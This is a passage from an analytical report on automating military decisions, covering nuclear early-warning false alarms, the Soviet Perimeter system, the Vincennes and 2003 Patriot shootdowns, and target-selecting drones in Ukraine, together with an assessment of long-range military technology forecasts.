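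The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the American alarms could have been much more dangerous if they had coincided with a real Soviet launch. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired submarine missiles in a training exercise. According to a memo at the National Security Archive, the projected path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, and the conference ended after five minutes, once both tracked missiles turned out to be heading for Kamchatka. If the chip had failed at that moment, the satellites, which were the officers' most reliable check, would have appeared to confirm that an attack had begun.

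Officials at the time disagreed about how worried to be. Brown wrote in 1979 that the November alarm was on the whole reassuring, but after the alarms of May and June 1980 he told Carter that the situation was "very serious". He still believed that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible step. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, was disturbed by the complacency he saw. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and Washington sent a reply that Shulman thought gratuitously insulting.

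### Perimeter

Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. Their radars were too close to Soviet territory to give leaders enough time, and the planners expected enough missiles to survive an attack. According to Podvig, one Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

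The procedure therefore had two steps. In peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If a warning looked serious, the leaders could issue a "preliminary command", which made it possible to transmit an order but did not launch anything. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, which would not follow a false warning. The leaders could order a launch only after that confirmation.

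An enemy could still defeat this arrangement by killing the leaders while they waited. Perimeter, a backup system that the Soviet Union developed by the 1980s, was meant to prevent this. Its command rockets carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and could send the launch order directly to missiles in their silos. The preliminary command also gave a reserve command post the power to order a launch, but only if there had been nuclear explosions and the post had lost contact with both the leaders and the General Staff.

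Once the officers at this post had fired the command rockets, the order travelled to the silos automatically. Before that, the leaders had to issue the preliminary command and the officers had to judge the situation, though it is not clear how much freedom they had to refuse. Soviet officials also discussed a fully automatic mode, often called the Dead Hand, which they would switch on in a crisis after warning the enemy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the Dead Hand as a precedent for automating launch decisions, but according to Podvig, the idea did not win enough support and the system never operated in this mode.

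Perimeter could even encourage caution. Leaders who trust it to retaliate even if they are killed can wait for the missiles to land, instead of deciding earlier for fear that a first strike will make retaliation impossible. RAND's war-prevention panel had proposed delayed-response weapons in 1964 for much the same reason.

Waiting for explosions protects against a faulty satellite, but not against an accidental explosion that also cuts communications. In that case a few officers in a bunker would have to decide whether a war had started, with less information than anyone else. Blair was uneasy about giving so few people this power in such a highly automated system. Secrecy was another weakness. A backup that the enemy does not know about cannot deter an attack on the leaders, though it can still reassure them.

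Russia may now rely less on waiting. Its published 2020 doctrine allowed nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles were on their way, and the 2024 version extended this to mass launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the reasons for the older procedure have not changed, so the wording may be intended mainly to keep an attacker uncertain.

### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

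Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that Russian and Chinese hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and military AI were leaving American leaders too little time to detect an attack, decide and give orders. They proposed an AI system that would detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions made in advance.

Lowther and McGiffin's proposed "dead hand" shares a nickname with the Soviet Perimeter system but has a different purpose. Perimeter let leaders put off their decision until bombs had exploded, whereas Lowther and McGiffin wanted to respond faster than a president could. Under their plan, people would decide how to respond months or years earlier, in calm conditions. They would have more time to think, but they could not foresee a fault such as a chip that produces random twos. Petrov's best reason for doubt, that nobody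 starts a nuclear war with five missiles, would be in the program only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replied within a month that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, also ruled out AI for nuclear command that September, and the US government has since pledged to keep humans in control of the decision. Warnke's point about the silos also applies here. Hypersonic weapons may shorten the warning for Washington, but they do not help an enemy find submarines at sea. If the danger is that the president will die before giving an order, the United States can arrange for successors and airborne command posts to give it later instead of speeding up the decision.

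Lowther and McGiffin returned to the subject five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. They wrote that nobody knows whether the existing system would let a president make a timely and accurate decision to retaliate. They have a point, since no president has ever had to join a missile attack conference for a real attack. But an automatic system would be equally untested, and its designers would have no data from real nuclear attacks to train it on.

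The case for automation is stronger for a country with few missiles and no submarines, because it cannot count on retaliating after a first strike. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Such states often have poorer sensors, so they would have the most false alarms and the least time to check them.

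## Air defence: the Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot in 2003

A ship's crew under missile attack may have less than half a minute to respond and only one radar that can detect the missile, whereas a president who receives a nuclear warning has a few minutes and can often wait for a second sensor. Missile defence was therefore the first kind of combat in which armed forces widely stopped requiring a person to approve each shot.

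In 1961, officers at sea still followed a battle by voice radio, telephone and grease pencil, and weapons had become so fast that a report could be out of date before it reached the commander. *The Role of Computers in Operations at Sea*, a student thesis written that year at the US Naval War College, proposed that computers take over some of the decisions as well as the plotting.

### The seconds available against a sea-skimming missile

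A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the water, so the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is close. The distance in kilometres at which the radar can first detect it is roughly 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the antenna's height and the missile's height, both in metres. For an antenna at 16 metres and a missile at 4 metres, this is 4.1 × (4 + 2), or nearly 25 kilometres. Raising the antenna to 36 metres adds only about 8 kilometres, and a more powerful radar doesn't extend the distance at all.

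The faster missile in the earlier warship example came into view at 24 kilometres and flew at 900 metres a second, so the ship had to fire within about 18 seconds. If the computer took 5 seconds to establish a track, instead of the 10 assumed there, people would still have only 13 seconds left.

An operator who is already watching the screen could approve one shot in that time, but the delay would leave no time for a second. If the ship fires as soon as the computer has a track, its missile meets the attacker 18 seconds after detection, which leaves just enough time to fire again if the first missile misses. Waiting even one second for a human before the first shot would use up that margin. If each shot has a 70 per cent chance of success, the attacker gets through 9 per cent of the time against two shots and 30 per cent against one. The ship could fire two missiles at once, but it would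 run out of them sooner.

Several attackers make the problem worse. If four missiles appear together and a person takes 5 seconds to approve each shot, only the first two approvals come in time.

Human approval also adds less here than almost anywhere else. The operator sees the same radar data as the computer, and hardly anything else crosses the sea at that height and speed, so the operator would rarely catch a mistake. Aircraft are much harder to identify, because airliners, friendly jets and enemy jets can all fly at similar speeds and heights.

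### What the operator can do in Aegis and Patriot

Aegis is the US Navy's system of radars, computers and missiles for defending ships, and Patriot is the Army's ground-based equivalent. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists both, along with the Phalanx gun, among weapons that can select and attack targets on their own under defined conditions. Whether they do depends on the mode the crew chooses.

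| Mode | What the machine does | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis, modes that require authorisation | Tracks targets and prepares the missiles | Decide whether to fire; nothing launches without approval |
| Aegis, fully automatic ("Auto-Special") | Fires at any track that meets conditions the crew set beforehand | Set the conditions, switch the mode on and stop the firing |
| Phalanx, automatic | Finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles | Apply a "hold fire" setting |
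| Patriot, semi-automatic | Classifies tracks and supports the engagement | Decide whether to fire; nothing launches without approval |
| Patriot, automatic | Fires at tracks that it classifies as threats | Halt the engagement, or keep the launchers on standby |

A Patriot operator can also abort a missile in flight, in either mode.

According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no friendly aircraft to hit. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly and civilian aircraft also fly. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, calls the automatic mode mostly all-or-none because operators have few points at which they can influence an engagement without stopping it.

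When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use this mode. It changed its mind after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. Hawley accepts that intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to take part in each step. But he objected to the Army trusting the automatic mode in general, and a paper he wrote in 1992 to warn against this had little effect.

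### Iran Air Flight 655

In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew had not fired, and the ship's Phalanx gun was on standby. The Navy then made clear to its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, equipped with the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which the U.S. Department of Defense published as *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team could compare the crew's memories with the ship's data tapes, which recorded the aircraft's movements second by second.

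The airliner took off 27 minutes late from an airport that the Iranian air force also used, and headed towards the Vincennes, which was in a gun battle with small Iranian boats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell onto the floor of the combat information centre. The ship's radar detected the airliner 87 kilometres away and tracked it correctly from then on.

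| | Aegis data | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use | Mode II, a military signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to nearly 13,000 feet at launch | Descending, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 710 kilometres an hour | About 820 kilometres an hour |
| Course | Inside its air corridor, 6 kilometres from the centre line | Leaving the corridor to attack |

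The error about the signal probably began with a badly designed instrument. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the instrument kept picking up signals from around the airport until someone moved its window by hand, which nobody did for almost 90 seconds. Investigators believed that the signal came from a military aircraft on the ground and that unusual atmospheric conditions had carried it to the ship. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and others repeated it.

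The altitude error is harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator, who passed reports to the captain's team, called out falling altitudes with growing urgency while his console showed the aircraft climbing. He may have confused the figures for range and altitude. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what he already believes. Several of the crew remembered a figure of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

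Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he learned of the aircraft. He was watching the boats on his main display, which could not show altitude, and relied on what his air-warfare adviser told him. The adviser had the correct altitude on his own console but did not check it, because he trusted the men who were shouting. One officer stood up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this.

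Rogers had told his superior that he would fire at 37 kilometres unless the aircraft turned away. When it reached that distance he waited, because it was not emitting radar signals, and he fired when it was about 18 kilometres away. The ship had broadcast repeated warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies, but the airliner could not receive the military ones, and its pilot was probably too busy with the climb to monitor the civilian frequency. The warnings also did not specify which aircraft they were for.

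The frigate USS Sides, about 33 kilometres away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain decided the aircraft was no threat, partly because it showed no radar emissions, and turned his attention elsewhere. His task was easier, since the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in a gun battle, but his decision shows that the available data did not have to be read as an attack.

The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. His superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because an unidentified aircraft would still have been closing on the ship without answering.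 Crowe's doubt is reasonable given the rules Rogers was following, but a steady climb is poor evidence of an attack, and Rogers had already waited when one sign of an attack was missing.

Crowe had at first given the public the crew's version. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists his statements that the aircraft was diving, flying faster than 500 miles an hour and outside its corridor, all of which the inquiry contradicted. Crowe and Frank Carlucci, the secretary of defence, later announced psychological testing for operators and changes to the Aegis displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, but they disciplined nobody.

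Crowe wrote that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that judgment to people. It gave the Vincennes crew correct figures for altitude and speed, which they misread or never looked at. Some writers treat the case as algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification, but the inquiry does not support that account.

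### The Patriot in Iraq

In March 2003, at the start of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The aircraft had begun its descent, and the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The Patriot crew believed it was coming straight at them.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out what went wrong. The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and was broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault its crew did not know about, so it did not answer the battery's signal. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler signal that coalition aircraft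 used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and given them little practice recognising false alarms. The British board found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

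US Central Command put more weight on the fault in the aircraft. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its investigators blamed the jet's identification equipment and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures. Both accounts can be true, because the procedures were part of the problem. A rule that lets a crew fire when an aircraft doesn't answer relies on every friendly aircraft having working identification equipment.

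After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted to check each target again before firing. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare and had forgotten, or did not know, that an automatic battery would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. There was no ballistic missile for the interceptors to hit, but the seeker on one of them picked up a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

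Central Command's account differs slightly. A news report in the AI Incident Database summarises its finding that the battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and the headquarters then made the same mistake. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigation as saying that the headquarters "had to quickly launch a countermissile". In this account, the director meant to fire. Hawley later led an Army study of these accidents, so his version deserves weight, but it partly rests on a guess about what the director was thinking. In either case, one order removed all of the delay that commanders had added less than two weeks before.

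False tracks were not rare. A television reporter travelling with a Patriot unit described operators wondering whether the targets on their screens were real. The reporter's account is also in the AI Incident Database.

The crews had some reason to trust the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. But because enemy missiles were so few, those two errors made up 18 per cent of its 11 engagements. A crew that saw a threat on the screen therefore had much more reason for doubt than one would expect from the low error rate per sortie.

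The Board concluded that the largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack, not the war in which Patriot was being used. It recommended more control for operators, better links between air defences, and repairs to the identification equipment, which had also performed badly in exercises. The British told their aircrews to test this equipment with a controller after take-off and planned a cockpit warning for every kind of failure.

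After the second accident, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, went further and stopped Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because permission would often come too late to stop a ballistic missile. The restriction did no harm, but only because no more missiles came. It was still in place in 2017.

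The Army began teaching operators that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. But it did not lengthen their training much, and it kept moving people to other jobs before they became experts. Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is in.

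### What more time would have changed

The data from the Vincennes's combat system were more accurate than the crew's judgment, whereas Patriot operators in Iraq deferred to a system that was wrong. More time would have helped in both cases, but to different degrees.

Rogers waited about a minute and a half after the airliner reached the distance at which he had planned to fire, and during that time he began to hear that it was descending. Because no one checked, the delay allowed a false belief to grow stronger. Reading the altitude from a console would have taken a second or two, and the correct figure had been there for minutes. Another minute might have helped if someone had used it to look, but the aircraft would have come nearly 12 kilometres closer. If it had been an F-14 carrying the Maverick missiles that the crew feared, it would already have been close enough to fire them when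 Rogers fired.

Delay alone could have saved the Tornado crew, even if nobody in the battery had doubted the computer or noticed a mistake, because the aircraft's movements would probably soon have corrected the computer's error. But the same delay could have killed the Patriot crew if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

There was already a useful delay before the Patriot fired on the F/A-18, and a longer one would have given headquarters a chance to discover that there was no missile. The crew could still have aborted the interceptors after launch. An Army board thought they had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considered that unfair because the board judged a decision made in seconds by what investigators learned later.

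In all three cases, the mistaken identification also made people think they had less time. A missile aimed at the battery required a decision within a minute, which a Tornado returning home did not. Once the Patriot crew accepted the computer's label, they therefore believed they had to act quickly, which gave them a reason not to check it. The label "F-14" had much the same effect on the Vincennes, though it came from a person.

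The two accidents seem to call for opposite training, since the Vincennes crew should have paid more attention to their displays and the Patriot crews less. In both cases, the crews did not check their information against a separate source, which is how NORAD had ended its false nuclear alarms. The adviser on the Vincennes could have compared the spoken reports with the data on the console, but the battery in Kuwait had few sources besides its own radar.

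Better design would have made such comparisons quicker. *Machine Failing* (2024) lists the Vincennes and the Patriot among accidents caused partly by flaws in how military software is bought and developed. The main Aegis display left out altitude, and Patriot's programmers described enemy missiles too broadly. Organisation matters as well. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, observes that the Army and Navy run very similar missile defences in very different ways, and that doctrine and training can make operators more or less likely to over-trust a machine.

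The Defense Science Board expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time. A crew would then have to fire at the missiles within seconds while taking longer over the aircraft. The crew would depend on the computer's classification to tell them apart, and classification was the part of Patriot that had failed in 2003.

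## Weapons that choose their own targets, and how the forecasts compare

Ships and missile batteries stopped requiring a person to approve each shot because missiles arrive within seconds. Small attack drones in Ukraine have also come to rely less on human control, mainly because jamming cuts the radio link to their pilots. By late 2026, both armies routinely used drones that finish an attack alone after a person has chosen the target. There is also fairly good evidence that Russia has used drones that choose the target themselves, but very little evidence of how often.

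### How a drone finishes an attack alone

A typical small attack drone carries a camera, an explosive charge and a radio. The operator watches the video and steers the drone into the target. The radio link often fails near the end of the flight, when the drone is closest to any jammer protecting the target and low enough for hills and buildings to block the signal.

Engineers deal with failed control links by attaching a small module to the drone, sometimes just a camera and a chip, according to CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*. The operator finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. The software stores that patch of the image and searches each new frame for the closest match, which is called image lock or target lock. It then calculates how far the drone is from a collision course and moves the controls to correct the error, which is called terminal guidance. Neither step needs the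 operator, so the software can continue if the link fails.

A simple lock follows a pattern without identifying it, so if the vehicle passes behind a tree, the software may start following a bush. Onboard recognition reduces this problem. A program trained on labelled pictures sorts the objects in view into types, so the drone can find the vehicle again when it reappears. The same program could pick out a vehicle that nobody had marked. A drone that finishes an attack and one that chooses its own target can therefore have the same airframe, camera and computer, as Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* points out. They differ in their software and in whether a person made the final choice.

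CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that the distance at which drones recognise targets has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and 2 kilometres in 72 seconds. A longer range gives the software a better chance of hitting the target, but the operator may have to decide earlier. A Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight, but a drone operator who loses the link just after marking a lorry from 2 kilometres away cannot call off the attack, even if a bus pulls up beside the lorry in the next 72 seconds.

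### Why jamming mattered more than speed

Image lock lets a drone finish its attack when its link to the operator fails. It does not make the drone fly faster, and a person still takes time to find and choose the target. Armies also dealt with failing links by trailing a fibre-optic cable behind the drone, which Russia was the first to do on a large scale. In 2025 Russia also began using mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals, and it relied on them more after SpaceX cut off its troops' unauthorised Starlink satellite terminals in February 2026. The cable and the relays both keep the operator connected, so an army that mainly wanted to remove human delay would have had little reason to adopt them.

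Flying without a link also prevents the enemy from tracing a signal back to the operator. The link can break even without jamming. Ukraine's Hornet drone communicates through Starlink, and steep dives can turn its antenna away from the satellite. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian regiment, describes this in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*.

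Saving people's time plays some part. Ukraine has the smaller army and, UNIAN reports, hopes to reduce the number of decisions each operator must make so that one person might control many drones. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert says that an operator far from the target sometimes cannot react in the fractions of a second available. But if speed had been the main reason, armies would probably have automated the search for targets first, because it takes much longer than the final dive.

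### Use and hit rates in Ukraine

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, gave the best early figures. Breaking Defense (2025) reported her count of about 10,000 AI-guided drones, which she said might be much too low. She estimated that Ukraine wanted to increase AI-guided drones from 0.5 per cent of its drone purchases to at least half in 2025, or about a million drones.

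Ukraine probably missed that target. Its defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but the *Hindustan Times* report of this gives no totals. If AI guidance had already accounted for half of successful strikes in January, the total number of successful strikes must have grown at least fivefold since then. If the total stayed roughly the same, the January share was a tenth or less.

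According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises a drone's success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. CSIS describes this as a three- to fourfold improvement, although the midpoints of those ranges, 15 and 75 per cent, differ by a factor of five. The definition of success is also fairly generous, since Ukrainian forces expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point, and a near miss may destroy a van but not a tank.

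The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, claims a wider range for its TFL-1 module, from two to five times the normal hit rate. The module costs $150 or more and adds 10 to 20 per cent to the price of a drone. If a $1,000 drone hits 15 per cent of the time, each hit costs about $6,700. With the module, the drone costs $1,150, and each hit costs about $3,800 if the hit rate doubles or about $1,500 if it rises fivefold. Even the company's lowest figure would therefore justify buying the module, without any gain in speed.

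### Attacks in which software may have chosen the target

The first well-known report of such an attack came from Libya, where the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord in Tripoli was fighting forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The United Nations (2021) panel monitoring the arms embargo wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that circles over an area before diving onto a target. The panel said that such weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to the operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

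This describes only what the weapon could do. In its narrative, the panel identifies no particular attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, and no death from one. Its sentence about the convoys also covers ordinary remotely piloted drones. The panel wrote that the weapons engaged the troops "remotely", which would also fit an operator steering by video. The panel did establish that Turkey had supplied the Kargu-2 in breach of the embargo.

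The panel also reported that Turkish advisers helped the Tripoli government's forces plan in phases and respond flexibly, while Haftar's side had to clear every military decision at the highest level. Haftar's forces therefore reacted more slowly, regardless of the Kargu-2's effect.

*Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a test near the town of Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024, in which Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" reportedly killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. The story became public only in June 2026 and depends on a drone maker's unconfirmed account. The company had an interest in the publicity, but it was also admitting to something that many people would condemn, so the account may well be true. In March 2025, Bondar told Nover, for *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*,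 that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield, so she evidently did not know of any such use.

The best-documented case is the attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which The New York Times investigated. Russian operators sent about six small drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. One missed, struck an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, died of their injuries.

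Ukrainian specialists found cameras on the drones but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The missing antennas alone prove little, because a drone can fly to fixed coordinates without a radio. The stronger evidence was a small computer in two of the drones, an Nvidia Jetson Orin, which sells from $249. Its contents were unencrypted, so the specialists could read the stored pictures of the terrain and the code listing the kinds of object to attack. The drone had apparently been trained to recognise propane tanks. Bondar called the computer "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, according to The San Juan Daily Star, which reprinted the investigation.

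However, The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* says that the computers the specialists read came from other drones, not the one that killed the three people. *Hindustan Times*, by contrast, writes as if they had read the fatal drone's computer. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, also notes that the fatal drone's wreckage was not shown. All the physical evidence came from Ukraine, which is a party to the war, although Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. The group of drones could very likely choose targets, and the fatal one was likely doing so.

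People had still chosen the petrol station, and the software chose only what to hit there. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the station, so the three deaths did not result from the software mistaking people for propane tanks. An operator with a working video link might have steered past the building, or seen people and called off the attack. But an operator willing to attack a petrol station in a city might have gone ahead anyway.

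Ukraine uses similar technology. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, quotes Nick Brown, a Janes weapons analyst, as saying that Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto military targets as they found them. Zhluktenko, however, said in August 2026 that every system then on the battlefield had a human in the loop to a considerable extent. Both could be right if crews use the Hornet's autonomous functions only in some attacks, or if an operator monitors the drones through Starlink and can intervene. Anews notes that public information often does not show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

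On 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv with drones that used autonomous guidance. The city has one electronic system that disrupts satellite navigation and another that interferes with radio control. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Zelenskyy, explained in Adevărul's *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete* that when jamming stops a drone from identifying its target, some types keep searching until they run out of fuel, and others may strike without precise identification. The headline of Stanovych (2026), *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be*, describes the consequence for the city, where jamming that once made a drone miss may now cause it to hit something else.

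Beskrestnov's statement is expert testimony from one side, and no recovered code supports it, unlike the evidence investigators had in Zaporizhzhia. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, agrees that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Rob Lee, an American military analyst, says in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) that Russia already uses AI-equipped drones against both cities. He adds that the drones still make a significant number of errors in recognizing targets.

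Manufacturers' claims deserve much less weight. The Russian company Kalashnikov says its Kub-10ME drone, which appeared at the front in November 2026, identifies targets with an optical system and can hit moving ones. Nobody has independently confirmed this, according to UA.News' *The Russians have begun using a new Kub-10ME kamikaze drone* (2026). Even if true, the claim would not show whether the drone or its operator chooses the target. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 drones, but controlling a swarm's flight is different from letting it choose what to attack.

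### How accurate long-range military forecasts have been

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, two leaders of the US Army Research Laboratory, measured how well people in the 1990s had predicted the military technology of 2020. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), they took 81 statements from five sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, anything purely naval or aerial, and statements too vague to check.

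Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields from 0, for not true at all, to 1, for entirely true. A statement about a technology counted as entirely true if any country had a tested prototype, a product for sale or even an experimental version in use. Between four and ten scientists judged each statement, and where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view instead of averaging the scores.

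The mean score was 0.76. Forecasts about information, such as sensors, networks and command systems, averaged 0.87, while those about vehicles, weapons and protection averaged 0.65. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. The 1968 forecasts show a similar contrast between Wheeler, who wrote about computers in organisations, and Thring, who wrote about robots.

The study had no separate category for robots, but it lists the individual marks for two forecasts about them. Both received high marks, although hardly any soldiers had fought alongside such machines. Six of eight scientists gave 1 to the forecast that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, one gave 0.7 and one gave 0. Seven of nine gave 1 to the forecast that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout, and the others gave 0.7 and 0.3.

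The marks are high because one working example anywhere was enough to credit a forecast. Kott and Perconti defend this rule by arguing that armies often wait for a war before they buy a new weapon, so a lack of purchases is weak evidence about the technology. The rule is reasonable for deciding what research to fund, but it cannot show whether a forecast about how people would fight was right, because that also depends on what armies buy and trust. Some of the predictions were also easy, such as the novel's gun that would find a target and fire automatically, which the Phalanx gun had been doing at sea since 1980.

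Forecasts do much worse under a stricter rule. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who counted a forecast as successful only if its date was off by no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. Only 14 per cent of forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead passed. To pass, Westmoreland's automated battlefield, which he promised in ten years, would have had to arrive between 1976 and 1982, and Thring's object recognition between 1975 and 1981. Object recognition was more than 30 years late.

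Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count important technologies that the forecasters missed. Their 81 statements include swarms of armed drones and palm-sized scouts, but no drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable.

### The American goals of 2000

In October 2000 Congress went beyond forecasting and wrote goals for unmanned vehicles into law. Under the defence authorisation act for 2001, a third of deep-strike aircraft, which attack targets far behind the front, were to be unmanned by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The goals covered remotely controlled technology, so they could have been met with a distant operator still making every decision.

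The armed forces missed both goals. In 2010 people still flew all the long-range bombers, and the Pentagon had ended its main programme for an unmanned combat jet in 2006. Predator and Reaper drones were attacking targets in Afghanistan and Pakistan, but they were slow and could survive only where the enemy had little air defence. In 2012 the Congressional Research Service found that nearly a third of all American military aircraft were unmanned, but most of them were small scouts that soldiers launched by hand. In 2015 the Army had thousands of robots for dealing with bombs, but no unmanned combat vehicles in its regular units.

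The law allowed only five more years for unmanned ground vehicles than for unmanned aircraft, although the ground vehicles were harder to develop. A remotely piloted aircraft at high altitude has few obstacles to avoid, whereas a ground vehicle has to cope with ditches and fallen trees, and hills can block its radio signal. Congress could provide money and require reports, but neither could ensure that engineers would build a vehicle able to detect its surroundings.

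### Rawlins and the robot squadron

Gregory Rawlins, an American computer scientist, made a more successful forecast in *Shell-Shocked by Dr. Strangelove*, a chapter of his book *Moths to the Flame* (1996). He thought that in perhaps 20 to 30 years (2016 to 2026), one high-flying piloted aircraft could direct a squadron of small, cheap, disposable robot planes in a ground attack.

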